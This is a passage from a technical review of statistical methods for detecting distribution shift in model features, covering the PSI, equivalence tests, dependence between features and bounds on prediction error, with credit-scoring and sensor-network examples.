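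Both verdicts are correct. The ages of cancer patients certainly changed, but by less than the conventional cut-off for a shift. Whether a change of this size matters depends on how the data will be used, which neither a critical value nor a conventional cut-off takes into account.

### Effect sizes and overlap

In their 2023 review, du Pisanie and colleagues argue that rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically and that p-values are of little use when a bank scores millions of customers. They propose two measures of the size of a change that are meant to be easier to interpret than the PSI.

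For a bin with training share q_j and test share P_j, they define an effect size as the change divided by the standard deviation of a yes/no variable with probability q_j:

γ_j = |P_j − q_j| / √(q_j(1 − q_j)).

The effect size for the whole feature is the average of these values, weighted by the training shares. The other measure is the overlap, Σ min(q_j, P_j), which is the probability that the two distributions have in common. Neither formula contains the sample size, but sampling noise still affects the shares used in both.

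The first row below is the small rise in the share of men that a significance test detected with 100,000 customers. The other rows come from their simulations with 10,000 customers:

| Change | PSI | Effect size | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men: 50% to 50.5% | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 99.5% |
| Enquiries: none 30% to 40%, two 20% to 10% | 0.095 | 0.117 | 89.6% |
| Cards elsewhere: none 50% to 30%, one 30% to 50% | 0.205 | 0.332 | 79.6% |
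| Existing customers: 80% to 75% | 0.016 | 0.132 | 94.7% |
| Application method: branch 30% to 25%, online 40% to 45% | 0.024 | 0.100 | 93.0% |
| Province: largest 40% to 35%, second 30% to 35% | 0.010 | 0.061 | 95.3% |

du Pisanie and colleagues recommend treating an effect size above 0.1 as practically significant. This is a much stricter standard than a PSI of 0.1. For a yes/no feature, it allows a rise from 50% to 55%, where the PSI allows 65.5%, and from 1% to 2%, where the PSI allows 6.3%. But they chose the number by looking at their own simulations, and it did not work in all of them. In the simulation with six shifted inputs, including the last three in the table, only two had an effect size above 0.1. A cut-off of 0.05 identified all six. The new measure therefore needs a conventional cut-off just as the PSI does.

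The weighting also makes the effect size insensitive to rare values in features with many categories. If one category grows from 1% to 6% while nine others shrink equally from 11% each, the PSI is 0.092, just under its cut-off. The effect size is only 0.023, because the category that changed most has a weight of 1%.

Overlap is easier to explain to people without statistical training, which du Pisanie and colleagues consider important in banking. It also shows that the same PSI cut-off allows different amounts of change in different features. At a J of 0.1, the overlap is 84.5% for a balanced yes/no feature, 87% for a normal feature whose mean has moved, and almost 95% for a flag that started at 1%. Overlap depends only on absolute changes in probability, so it also gives little weight to a rare value that becomes several times more common.

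A measure based on relative change has the opposite weakness. du Pisanie and Visagie take the largest value of |P_j − q_j|/q_j over the bins and compare it with a tolerance that the lender sets, such as 20%. The lender can set a smaller tolerance for products on which it could lose more, and can leave out groups of applicants it would refuse anyway. In the 2023 simulations, this measure classified income as unstable, although its distribution had not changed, because one income group had grown by chance from 3% to 3.7% of the sample, a relative change of 24%.

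The province and application inputs in the table also show the effect of noise. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that both moved by five percentage points, yet one PSI is about 2.4 times the other, which they treat as a weakness of the index. But the specified proportions give almost equal values of J, 0.014 and 0.015, so the difference in PSI must come from the simulated samples, even with 10,000 customers in each.

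None of these measures shows how a change affects the predictions. When the enquiries and cards inputs shifted together, the average default probability fell only from 9.92% to 9.69%, because one change lowered the risk and the other raised it. In the simulation with six smaller shifts, no shifted input had a PSI above 0.025, but the average default probability rose to 10.67%.

### Many features at once

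Lewis's lender had one score to check, but an analyst sorting features has to classify each one, so the number of errors grows with the number of features. If none of 57 features has shifted and an analyst tests each at the 5% level, about three will appear to have shifted. If the features are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 95%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 57 features is tested at a level of 0.09%. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × k/57, and declares the k features with the smallest p-values shifted. If the tests are independent, this keeps the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among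 the flagged features, below 5%.

Both corrections make it less likely that a stable feature is called shifted, but more likely that a shifted feature is called stable. The second mistake is more dangerous for someone who wants to rely on the stable features. With ten bins, 100 observations in each sample and a true J of 0.25, an uncorrected test detects the shift 68% of the time. After a Bonferroni correction, the PSI has to exceed 0.56 instead of 0.34, and the test detects the shift only 20% of the time. Adding more features to the dataset would lower that rate further.

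With very large samples, correcting for multiple comparisons hardly matters. Lu and colleagues applied a Bonferroni correction to their comparisons of cancer patients, and most of the chi-square tests were still significant.

A test whose null hypothesis is no shift can provide evidence of a shift but not of stability. A high p-value may mean that the distributions are alike or that the samples were too small to show a difference. If an analyst calls every feature with a high p-value stable, collecting less data could increase the number of features called stable.

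### Testing for stability

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by taking as its null hypothesis that the feature has shifted by at least some tolerance, such as a J of 0.1 or more. The analyst calls the feature stable only after rejecting this hypothesis, which requires an upper confidence limit for J below 0.1. Drug researchers use the same logic to show that two versions of a medicine reach similar levels in the blood, and Potgieter and colleagues relate their method to that literature.

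The null distribution from the previous section needs only one change. When J is not zero, PSI/(1/n + 1/m) approximately follows a noncentral chi-square distribution, whose extra parameter is J/(1/n + 1/m). Setting J to 0.1 and taking the 5% point gives the largest PSI at which the analyst may declare stability. For ten bins and a tolerance of 0.1, the results are:

| Observations in each sample | PSI needed to declare a shift | PSI needed to declare stability | Unshifted features declared stable |
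|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | above 0.34 | below 0.11 | 21% |
| 200 | above 0.17 | below 0.08 | 48% |
| 500 | above 0.07 | below 0.07 | 96% |
| 1,000 | above 0.03 | below 0.07 | nearly 100% |

With 100 observations in each sample, a PSI of 0.2 is not enough evidence to conclude either that the feature has shifted or that it is stable. With 1,000 observations in each, a PSI of 0.05 supports both conclusions, because the distribution has changed but by less than the tolerance. A rule that can only label a feature "stable" or "shifted" cannot describe either case.

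At 100 observations, the equivalence test declares a feature stable if its ten-bin PSI is below 0.11, which happens to be close to the plain cut-off of 0.1. A PSI below 0.1 is therefore fairly good evidence that J is below 0.1, even though the same rule rejects most unshifted features. This depends on the estimator. With a first-order logistic regression and a shift only in the mean, the test's limit would be about 0.007, and a plain cut-off of 0.1 would pass half of all features whose true J is exactly 0.1.

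With an equivalence test, multiple testing produces false findings of stability rather than of shift. If 57 features all had a J of exactly 0.1, a test at the 5% level would wrongly declare about three of them stable. A Bonferroni correction would reduce that number by making stability harder to establish, which suits a method that relies more heavily on stable features.

Two of the credit-scoring proposals include a tolerance but are not full equivalence tests. Du Pisanie and Visagie test the hypothesis that no risk group has changed by more than 20% of its size. They reject it only if the largest observed change is clearly greater than 20%, so an unclear result counts as stable. With ten groups, a group can appear to have changed by up to 43% without a rejection if there are 1,000 applicants, and by up to 22.3% if there are 100,000. To conclude that the groups were stable, an equivalence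 test on the smaller sample would instead require observed changes well below 20%.

Potgieter and colleagues give a portfolio one of three verdicts by comparing the approximate form of J given earlier, Σ (p_i − q_i)²/q_i, with two critical values. They use two tolerances for how far a category has moved, and in their applications the larger is twice the smaller. If no category has moved by more than the smaller tolerance, the portfolio gets a red verdict at most 5% of the time. If every category has moved by the larger tolerance, it gets a green verdict 10% of the time. The green verdict is close to an equivalence test, but it offers less protection when only two categories have moved that far, because the smaller total makes green more likely.

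The tolerance is a multiple of the sampling error, so it shrinks as the sample grows. With 50 customers in five categories, the smaller tolerance is about two customers per category, or 4 percentage points. With 10,000 customers in twenty categories, it is about 15 customers, or 0.15 percentage points. This keeps the mathematical approximation valid, but a large bank would again receive warnings about tiny changes, which is the objection to ordinary significance tests. A tolerance for stability should depend on how much change the model can withstand, not on the number of customers in the sample.

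### Defaults in monitoring software

Monitoring tools differ in both the measure and the cut-off they use. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* describes a PSI of 0.1 as a moderate difference and 0.2 as a severe one, usually with ten bins that each hold about a tenth of the baseline data. The severe level is lower than Lewis's 0.25 and, for a normal feature, corresponds to a mean shift of 0.45 standard deviations instead of 0.5.

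Deepchecks' *FeatureDrift* uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for numerical features and Cramér's V for categorical ones, with the PSI as an option for the latter. Features pass or fail only if the user adds a condition. By default, the library needs only 10 observations per sample and merges categories that hold less than 1% of the data. This merging can hide the rare values for which a cut-off on J is already lenient. The library can also combine the scores of all features into one number, weighted by each feature's importance to the model.

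IBM's *Feature drift evaluation metric* covers only features important to the model. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance (the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence), the total variation distance (the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any one event), and the overlap.

A cut-off of 0.1 on one of these measures is not equivalent to 0.1 on another. If the mean of a normal feature moves by 0.32 standard deviations, J is 0.1, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is about 0.13 and the Jensen–Shannon distance is about 0.11 in natural logarithms. For a balanced yes/no feature with the same J, Cramér's V is about 0.16 when the samples are equal in size. A cut-off of 0.1 on Cramér's V is therefore much stricter than 0.1 on J, because it corresponds to a J of about 0.04.

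Minitab sensibly advises users to adjust the thresholds according to how well they correspond to the model's performance. With a fixed set of bins, the PSI tends to fall as sample size increases, although Minitab states that it tends to rise and suggests that larger thresholds may suit a process with hundreds of observations per period. By the null formula given earlier, the average ten-bin PSI of an unshifted feature falls tenfold when each sample grows from 100 to 1,000 observations. If the true J is 0.1, the average falls from about 0.28 to about 0.12. Larger samples therefore justify lowering the threshold if the aim is to detect any change, and keeping it the same if the aim is to detect changes above a given size.

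## What marginals miss: dependence between features

Even an exact J for every feature would not show whether the dependence between features has changed. For example, half of a bank's applicants might hold a card with another provider and half might be existing customers, both last year and this year. But existing customers may have held most of the cards last year, and new customers may hold most of them this year. The relationship between the two features would then have reversed without changing either marginal.

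### Marginal and joint divergence

A marginal KL divergence can never exceed the joint one, because the conditional term in the chain rule is never negative. This is true in both directions, so it also holds for J. If one feature's true marginal has shifted, the joint distribution must have shifted too. An estimated divergence above 0.1 is weaker evidence of a shift, because it can arise by chance.

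The reverse inference fails completely. Take two standard normal features whose correlation is 0.9 in training and −0.9 in the test data. Each feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both populations, so both marginal divergences are zero. The joint divergence for a correlation that changes from ρ to −ρ is

KL = 2ρ²/(1 − ρ²),

which is 8.5 here, in either direction. To produce the same J with a shift in the mean of a single feature, an analyst would have to move it by more than four standard deviations. Simply checking whether the two features have the same sign would reveal which population an example came from 86% of the time.

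The divergences of independent features add up, so 57 features with a J of 0.09 each would all pass a cut-off of 0.1, but their joint J would be 5.1. If the features are normal and only their means shift, the best classifier could tell these training examples from test examples with 87% accuracy.

When features are dependent, the joint J can be far above or below the sum of the marginal J values. Suppose that two normal features have a correlation of 0.9 in both populations and that each mean moves by 0.3 standard deviations, so that each marginal J is 0.09. If both means rise, the joint J is 0.095, barely more than for one feature. If one rises and the other falls, the joint J is 1.8, because examples with one high and one low value were rare in training.

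This matters for Liu and Ziebart's experiments, where the probability of drawing an example depended on its position along a principal component. A principal component combines many features, so a large shift along it may change each marginal only slightly.

### A stable feature that stops predicting

A smaller example shows what an unnoticed change in dependence can do to a prediction. Two yes/no features, x1 and x2, are each "yes" half the time, and the label y always equals x2. In training, x1 agrees with x2 in 90% of cases, and in the test data it agrees in only 10%:

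| x1 | x2 | y | Training share | Test share | Test share / training share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 45% | 5% | 1/9 |
| Yes | No | No | 5% | 45% | 9 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 5% | 45% | 9 |
| No | No | No | 45% | 5% | 1/9 |

This is pure covariate shift, since the two features determine the label in the same way in both populations. Each feature's marginal is 50% in both populations, so the rule classes both features as stable. The KL divergence between the joint distributions is 0.8 log 9, or 1.76, in each direction.

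A classifier that uses only x1 learns to predict that y equals x1. It is right 90% of the time in training and 10% in the test data. If it keeps the 90% confidence it learned, its log loss rises from 0.47 bits to 3.0 bits, three times the loss of a coin flip. P(y|x1) changes although P(y|x1, x2) does not, as with the default rate of card holders in the scorecard example, but here the relationship between x1 and y reverses.

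The conditional weights in Liu and Ziebart's classifier can correct this. For the view x1, they equal the ratios in the last column, because the marginal of x1 is the same in training and test. Among training examples with x1 = yes, 90% have the label "yes" and get a weight of 1/9, while 10% have the label "no" and get a weight of 9. The weighted share of "yes" labels is therefore 10%, as in the test population.

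But the repair greatly reduces the effective sample size. In a training sample of 100, about ten examples have disagreeing features, and they carry 90% of the total weight, so the effective sample size is about 12.

The repair also requires a density estimate that can represent the change. Liu and Ziebart's first-order logistic regressions include no products of features. In this example, neither mean has moved, so the best such regression gives a density ratio of 1 everywhere. All the weights then equal 1, and the classifier uses the training statistics for x1 unchanged. The regression also fails on the two normal features, because the log of their density ratio is 9.5 times the product x1x2. Adding a product term solves both cases, but with 57 features there are 1,596 such terms to estimate.

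The amount of harm depends on whether the model includes x2. A classifier with both features can learn that x2 determines the label and ignore x1. Regularisation discourages this because it favours spreading weight over features that agree in training. Under a strong squared penalty, x1 gets 80% of the weight of x2. Their contributions then nearly cancel in the 90% of test cases where the features disagree, so the classifier still predicts the correct label, but its score is close to the decision threshold.

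### Checking features in groups

A view can contain several features, so an analyst could treat x1 and x2 as one view, whose J of 3.5 is far above the cut-off. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (2025) suggests similar grouping for TRIPODD, which tests features one at a time for their part in a model's drift. The paper acknowledges that a combination of features can cause a drift without any single feature failing the test, but it considers this a rather special case and expects distinct features to cause most drifts in tables whose features are meaningful and uncorrelated.

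Grouping requires knowing which features belong together. Testing every pair of 57 features takes 1,596 comparisons, each noisier than a comparison of single features. With ten bins per feature, a pair has 100 cells. Under the null formula, the PSI of an unshifted pair would average about 2 with 100 observations in each sample, and about 0.2 even with 1,000.

Comparing pairs of features can also miss a change that involves three. Suppose three yes/no features contain an even number of yeses in 90% of training cases and 10% of test cases, with the four even combinations equally common and the four odd ones equally common. Every feature and every pair then has the same distribution in training and test, but the joint KL divergence is again 1.76.

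Tracking correlations takes less work, because each pair of features needs only one number. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) describes two detectors from 2024, DD-SCC and DD-KRC, that measure rank correlations between features over sliding windows. It warns that they can raise false alarms when a spurious correlation changes, for instance when a hidden common cause of two features shifts. Whether such an alarm is false depends on the predictor. In the two-feature example, the link between x1 and the label is spurious in this sense, but the alarm would be useful to a bank whose model relied on x1.

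### Testing each feature given the others

In a sensor network, an attacker may deliberately keep the marginals unchanged. *Feature Shift Detection* (Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye, 2021) considers an attacker who controls some of the sensors and wants their readings to look normal. The attacker can imitate the usual distribution of those sensors but cannot see the others, and so cannot reproduce the dependence between the two groups. Comparing marginals therefore does not reveal the attack.

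Testing each feature's conditional distribution given all the other features can detect changes in dependence that the marginals miss. The null hypothesis for feature j is that P(x_j|x_-j) is the same in the training and test samples for every value of x_-j. The test statistic averages the difference between the two conditional distributions over observed values of the other features.

Kulinski and colleagues compare three ways to calculate this statistic. One collects the nearest neighbours of a point, judged on the other features, and compares their values of x_j with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. Another fits a multivariate normal distribution to each sample and applies the same statistic to values drawn from the fitted conditionals. The third, their preferred method, compares the slopes of the two fitted log densities. It is fast because

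log P(x) = log P(x_j|x_-j) + log P(x_-j),

and the last term does not depend on x_j. The slope of the joint log density in the direction of x_j is therefore also the slope of the conditional one, so a single gradient serves all the features.

One study simulated 25 sensors with four patterns of dependence. To imitate an attack, it shuffled one sensor's readings across the test sample, which preserves that sensor's marginal but breaks its link to the others. The mutual information between that sensor and the rest measures how strong the link was, and it equals KL(P_train||P_test), the size of the joint shift caused by the attack. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.2 means that the other sensors explain 33% of the variance of the normal variable underlying the sensor's readings, and a value of 0.01 means 2%.

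A method had to detect the attack and name the right sensor. The table gives its recall, the share of attacks for which it did both:

| Mutual information | Slopes of log density | Normal model, KS | Nearest neighbours, KS | Marginal KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.00 |

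The marginal test has zeros because the experiment was designed with no marginal shift to find. The other columns show how much dependence the conditional tests need. Nearest neighbours had the highest recall at 0.01, but more than half of its alarms at that level were wrong. The slope method took 0.044 seconds per test, compared with 1.4 seconds for the normal model with KS and 2.2 for nearest neighbours. It worked even though its normal model did not fit these data, in which each sensor's readings piled up at both ends of the range.

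Identifying several compromised sensors was harder. With three and a mutual information of 0.2, the slope method found about 80% of them under three of the patterns and 50% under the fourth, even though it was given the number of compromised sensors. If the sensors are independent, Kulinski and colleagues see little hope of detecting an attacker who matches the marginals.

Their results on real time series were much weaker. They used household energy measurements, gas sensor readings, and daily deaths from COVID-19 in ten US states. With the data in time order, the standard version of the slope method reported a shift in every comparison, because the data change naturally over time. When they raised the threshold to allow for this change, recall in the detection stage fell to 9% for energy, 2% for gas and 0% for COVID-19. A more flexible density model raised recall to 63% for energy, but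 the method also identified the right sensor in only 4% of the energy attacks.

When they shuffled the time order and kept the dependence between features, the normal model with the same adjusted threshold detected 96%, 100% and 83% of the attacks. The main difficulty was therefore telling an attack apart from ordinary change. A bank would face the same problem, since the dependence between income, debt and age also drifts without anyone interfering.

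### Locating the shift with a classifier

A classifier that separates training from test examples can detect changes in dependence without a density model. Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction*, use one to find the features responsible for a shift. Their method, DF-Locate, works as follows:

1. Train a random forest to tell the two samples apart, and estimate the total variation distance from its accuracy on held-out examples.
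2. Rank the features by how much they helped the forest.
3. Remove the most important ones, taking more of them when the estimated distance is large.
4. Repeat until the distance falls to 0.02, half the features are gone, or no further feature qualifies.
5. Find the point where removing more features stopped reducing the distance by much, and keep only the removals up to that point.

DF-Locate was tested on datasets with between 8 and 198,473 features, after 5%, 10% or 25% of the features in one of the two samples had been altered. Two of the ten types of alteration leave every marginal unchanged. One shuffles each chosen feature separately. The other shuffles the chosen features together, so that each example receives all of its values for those features from one other example. Methods that score features one at a time failed completely on both, while DF-Locate found most of the altered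 features. Forests and other tree-based classifiers also located shifts better than logistic regression, which is consistent with the first-order regression's failure on the two-feature example.

Grouping features into views can still miss a change in the dependence between views. Shuffling a set of features together preserves their joint distribution and that of the remaining features, and changes only the dependence between the two sets. If an analyst made each set a view, both views would therefore have a divergence of zero. On simulated data with known distributions, DF-Locate scored lowest on this and related changes in dependence.

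It may also be impossible to say which features have shifted. If half the features are involved in such a shift, swapping the roles of the two halves describes the data equally well. DF-Locate therefore assumes that fewer than half have changed. In the two-feature example, the conditional distribution of x1 given x2 has changed exactly as much as that of x2 given x1, and removing either feature makes the shift disappear. If an analyst removes x2 and keeps x1, the remaining distribution is unchanged, but the classifier is wrong 90% of the time.

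*Feature Shift Localization Network* (Barrabés, Mas Montserrat and colleagues, 2025) introduced a successor to DF-Locate called FSL-Net, a neural network trained on 1,350 datasets with simulated shifts. It takes two new samples and estimates the probability that each feature has shifted, without further training. It was about 36 times as fast as DF-Locate on average, with similar accuracy, though it did worse on very small changes to the values. On medical data from the UK Biobank, it took 2 minutes, while DF-Locate took up to 13 hours.

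They also tried a version close to a marginal rule. It summarises each feature's distribution by measures such as its mean, spread and histogram, and calls the feature shifted if the average difference between the samples exceeds a threshold. With the best threshold, its F1 score was 0.307, compared with 0.894 for the full network. Missing dependence explains only part of this gap, because most of the alterations did change the marginals. When a network replaced the fixed threshold but used the same marginal summaries, the score rose to 0.710. Adding summaries that combine several features raised it to 0.889 with the same training time. By this comparison, the crude threshold lowered the score more than the restriction to marginals did.

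Tests of the whole distribution have their own practical problems at large scale. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) compared marginal and joint tests on artificial data streams where the features' distribution stays fixed while their relation to the label changes. KL divergence and the PSI detected nothing in four of the five families of streams, and the fifth had an unintended change in a marginal. Four joint tests detected the change in all five, but they had access to the label, which the sorting rule lacks.

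Pullu and colleagues then added an artificial label to 137.5 million rows from the online retailer Trendyol and changed how it depended on the features. A fast version of maximum mean discrepancy, a kernel-based distance, detected 80.4% of the positions with strong changes and gave false alarms at 3.2% of unchanged positions. With weak changes, which altered fewer than 0.6% of the labels, it could not reliably distinguish changed positions from unchanged ones. Three other tests raised an alarm at almost every position. One of them failed because columns resembling identification numbers always differed between samples taken from different positions in the table. The changes also altered how common the positive label was, so even the 80.4% detection rate does not reflect dependence alone.

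### Marginal tests on learned representations

A marginal test can detect a change in dependence if the analyst first combines the features. In the example with two normal features, the variance of x1 + x2 falls from 3.8 to 0.2 and the variance of x1 − x2 rises from 0.2 to 3.8. Each combination has a J of 8.5, and the two add up to the joint J of 17. In the yes/no example, a feature that records whether x1 and x2 agree has a J of 3.5, which is also the full joint value. No combination can have a larger divergence than the joint distribution, so a true shift in a combined feature always reflects a real shift in the inputs.

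A trained classifier already provides such combinations, because each of its outputs depends on many inputs. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tested this idea on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They altered the test sets in several ways, such as adding noise, rotating images, removing examples of one class, and making small changes designed to mislead a classifier. They applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to each dimension separately, with a Bonferroni correction, and compared the results with those of a kernel test on all dimensions together.

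The table shows the share of shifts they detected:

| Representation and test | 100 test images | 1,000 test images |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, separate tests | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Pixels, kernel test | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| Classifier outputs, separate tests | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Classifier outputs, kernel test | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Untrained autoencoder, kernel test | 0.43 | 0.61 |

Separate tests on the classifier's ten class probabilities did best. Running only ten tests instead of hundreds or thousands helps because the Bonferroni correction is milder, but this cannot be the main reason. With 1,000 images, separate tests on four other representations, each with 32 dimensions, detected only 54% to 56% of the shifts, about the same as separate tests on the pixels.

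The advantage is clearest for the designed changes. Pullu and colleagues repeated the pixel tests and got results close to the original ones overall. With 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, their separate pixel tests detected none of the designed changes, and their kernel test detected 7%. They explain that the changes push an image across the classifier's decision boundary but barely affect the distribution of any single pixel. In the original experiments, tests on the classifier's outputs detected 83% of such shifts across the two datasets.

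Marginal tests also work well on some shifts. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) finds separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests very suitable when the mean of every feature changes, and detectors trained on earlier examples of drift could not do significantly better. If most shifts in practice change some marginals, such tests will usually detect that a dataset has shifted, since a change in one feature is enough. The sorting rule requires more, because it also assumes that every feature without a detected change is stable.

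Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that it is trivial to construct a shift that a given representation hides, though they expect such shifts to be extremely unlikely unless someone causes them on purpose. The two-feature example is such a shift. A classifier trained on x1 predicts "yes" for half the cases in both populations, with the same confidence, so testing its outputs doesn't detect the shift. Testing the inputs' marginals doesn't detect it either, even though the classifier's accuracy falls from 90% to 10%.

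Results in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, 2026) also suggest that a neural network's representation can retain some differences and lose others. The researchers ran photographs through two image classifiers and recorded the activations just before the final layer, 2,048 numbers in one network and 1,280 in the other. They rescaled each image's activations to sum to one and used KL divergence to compare them with the average for a class. Turkish road scenes were clearly further from the average Indian road scene than other Indian scenes were, but standing cats were no further from the average sleeping cat than other sleeping cats were.

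Ponde and colleagues suggest that the networks' training task did not require them to learn pose. The difference between the roads may partly reflect the photographs, since the Indian and Turkish images came from separate collections while all the cat images came from one. Their measure also differs from a feature's marginal divergence because it compares the pattern across neurons in one image with an average pattern, whereas the sorting rule would compare one neuron's values across many images.

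A separate experiment on language models compared neurons one at a time, using 100 sentences per topic and a 50-bin histogram for each neuron. Because this ignores correlations between neurons, the experiment also compared the covariance matrices of the compressed activations. In both models, the covariances for sentences about computer science and lines from Shakespeare differed far more than chance would explain. For hateful and non-hateful tweets about an election, the difference was significant at the 5% level in one model (p = 0.025) but not in the other (p = 0.13).

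## When a shift in a feature matters for prediction

A feature can be "stable" in two senses. Its marginal distribution P(x_v) can stay the same between training and test, and so can its relation to the label, P(y|x_v). A divergence between marginals measures only the first kind of stability, but a model's predictions depend heavily on the second.

### Four cases

Either property can hold without the other. Credit scoring supplies an example of each combination:

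| | Relation to default unchanged | Relation to default changed |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal unchanged | Half of applicants hold a card elsewhere, then and now. 17% of them default, against 3% of the others. J = 0 | Half still hold a card elsewhere, but now 3% of them default, against 17% of the others. J = 0 |
| Marginal shifted | Every debt grows 2.7-fold, and each level of debt carries the same risk as before. J = 1 | A new provider adds one enquiry to every record. J is infinite |

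The case at the top right could arise if holding a card with another provider used to be a sign that someone was overstretched, but became a sign of good credit after those providers tightened their checks. A bank that lends only to people without such a card expects 3% of them to default and sees 17%. If the other inputs have not changed either, the unlabelled test data have the same distribution they would have had without the reversal, so no test on those data can detect it, whether it compares marginals or joint distributions. The overall default rate is also still 10%, so the bank has to check which of the defaulters held cards.

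The growth in debts has the opposite effect on the rule. Suppose the log-odds of default are −3 + 0.5z, where z is the logarithm of the amount outstanding, in standard deviations from its training mean. If the mean of z rises by one standard deviation, J is ten times the usual cut-off of 0.1. A scorecard that has learned the risk curve still gives every applicant the right probability, so it predicts the resulting rise in the default rate from 5.3% to 8.3%.

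The scorecard's error rate also rises if the bank uses it to predict who will default. Almost no borrower has a default probability above 50%, so the scorecard predicts that almost everyone will repay and is wrong about the ones who don't. No other rule based on debt would do better. A higher error rate can therefore mean that the cases have become harder to predict, even if nothing is wrong with the model.

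For the enquiries, suppose that default rates in training were 4% for applicants with no enquiries, 6%, 8%, 11% and 15% for those with one to four, and 20% for those with five or more. J is infinite because no applicant has zero enquiries any more. Nobody's risk has changed, so 7.7% of applicants will default, but the scorecard scores each of them as someone with one more enquiry and predicts about 10%.

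### Splitting a shift into parts

DetectShift, the framework of Polo and colleagues, measures these kinds of shift on one scale. It uses the identity KL(x, y) = KL(x) + KL(y|x) and its mirror image,

KL(x, y) = KL(y) + KL(x|y),

with every term comparing the test distribution with the training distribution. For the three cases in which something changed, and with only one input in each, the parts are:

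| Case | Inputs | Label | Label given input | Input given label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards reverse | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Debts grow | 0.50 | 0.008 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| One extra enquiry | 0.40 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Only the first column needs no labels from the test population. The second needs test labels, but nobody has to match them to inputs, so a count of defaults is enough. The other three need test cases with both inputs and label. (There is a way to estimate the label shift without test labels, from a classifier's pattern of errors, but it assumes that the inputs given the label have not changed.)

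DetectShift estimates the total shift with a classifier that distinguishes the training sample from the test sample using the inputs and label together. Classifiers that use only the inputs or only the label give the first two columns, and subtracting each of these from the total gives the conditional parts.

DetectShift runs a separate significance test for each part. It uses an ordinary permutation test for the total shift, the shift in the inputs and the shift in the label. To test the inputs given the label, it shuffles only among cases with the same label. To test the label given the inputs, it replaces the test labels with draws from an estimate of P(y|x), so the false-alarm rate is only as reliable as that estimate.

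If a model judged by log loss has learned the training relation exactly, the label-given-input part is its average extra loss on the test data compared with the best possible model. Federici and colleagues define test error as this extra loss. The reversed cards add 0.13 per applicant, the extra enquiry adds 0.004 and the larger debts add nothing. The extra loss does not include the input part, although that is the largest part in two of the three cases and the only one an analyst can estimate without labels.

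Federici and colleagues also prove that when the relation changes, any model's training error and test error add up to at least a fixed multiple of the concept shift. With the reversed cards and equal amounts of training and test data, the sum is at least 0.06. A model that predicts a 10% risk for everyone reaches this minimum because it ignores the card.

### What a small divergence guarantees

A small J does limit the damage under some conditions. Pinsker's inequality states that the total variation distance between two distributions is at most √(KL/2), in either direction. The smaller of the two directions is at most J/2, so

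total variation ≤ √J / 2.

This bound on the total variation distance is 0.158 at J = 0.1 and 0.25 at J = 0.25. A predictor that uses only the feature x_v has a probability of error ℓ(x_v) at each value. If P(y|x_v) is the same in both populations, so is ℓ, and the expected error can change only because the frequencies of the values change. Since ℓ lies between 0 and 1, the change in expected error cannot exceed the total variation distance. A true J below 0.1 therefore limits the change in the error rate to about 16 percentage points.

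That argument gives no guarantee if P(y|x_v) changes, which can happen even under covariate shift, where P(y|x) for all the inputs together stays the same. In the two-feature example from the previous section, J was zero for each feature and P(y|x) had not changed, but the error rate of a classifier using one feature rose from 10% to 90%. A more general bound by Ben-David and colleagues, which Tian (2024) presents in *Lecture 2*, adds a term for the average change in the labelling function. In that example the term is 0.8, equal to the rise in the error rate.

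The predictor must also use only this feature. If it uses other features, its error at a given x_v depends on their values, and their distribution given x_v may have changed. The inequality still holds if J is computed for all the inputs jointly, but for 57 independent features with a J of 0.1 each, the bound is 1.19, which is useless because an error rate cannot change by more than 1.

The loss must also be bounded. Log loss is unbounded, so a rare feature value where the model is confidently wrong can raise it by any amount, even if J is tiny.

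When all the conditions hold, the bound is usually far too pessimistic. Pinsker's inequality accounts for little of the slack. At J = 0.1, the actual total variation distance (one minus the overlap) is 0.155 for a balanced yes/no feature, though only about 0.05 for a flag that starts at 1%. Most of the slack comes from allowing ℓ to be 1 wherever the test data have gained probability and 0 wherever they have lost it, when real error rates vary much less. The change in error is at most the total variation distance multiplied by the gap between the largest and smallest values of ℓ. For a yes/no label, this gap is at most one half if the predictor always picks the more likely label.

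At the original default rates of 17% for card holders and 3% for everyone else, a scorecard that predicts repayment for everyone has a gap of 0.14 between the two groups' error rates. If the share of card holders rises from 50% to 65.5%, which brings J to 0.1, the scorecard's overall error rate rises by 0.155 × 0.14, or 2.2 percentage points. Pinsker's upper bound on that rise is 16 points. For the debts, where J is 1, the bound is 50 points and the actual rise was 3.

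### Large shifts that do no harm

A feature can also shift a lot without affecting predictions if the model does not use it, for example because its weight is zero. The analyst should still find out why it shifted, because the same cause may have changed other inputs or the relation between the inputs and the label.

A feature can also shift within a range where the model's prediction is constant. Suppose a decision tree splits the amount outstanding once, at €10,000, and gives everyone above that figure the same risk. If debts of €20,000 grow to €60,000, J for the raw amounts can be very large, but no prediction changes. J computed on the tree's two bins is zero. Accuracy stays the same only if the true risk is also constant above €10,000. If the true risk keeps rising with the amount, the tree will underestimate the new applicants' risk.

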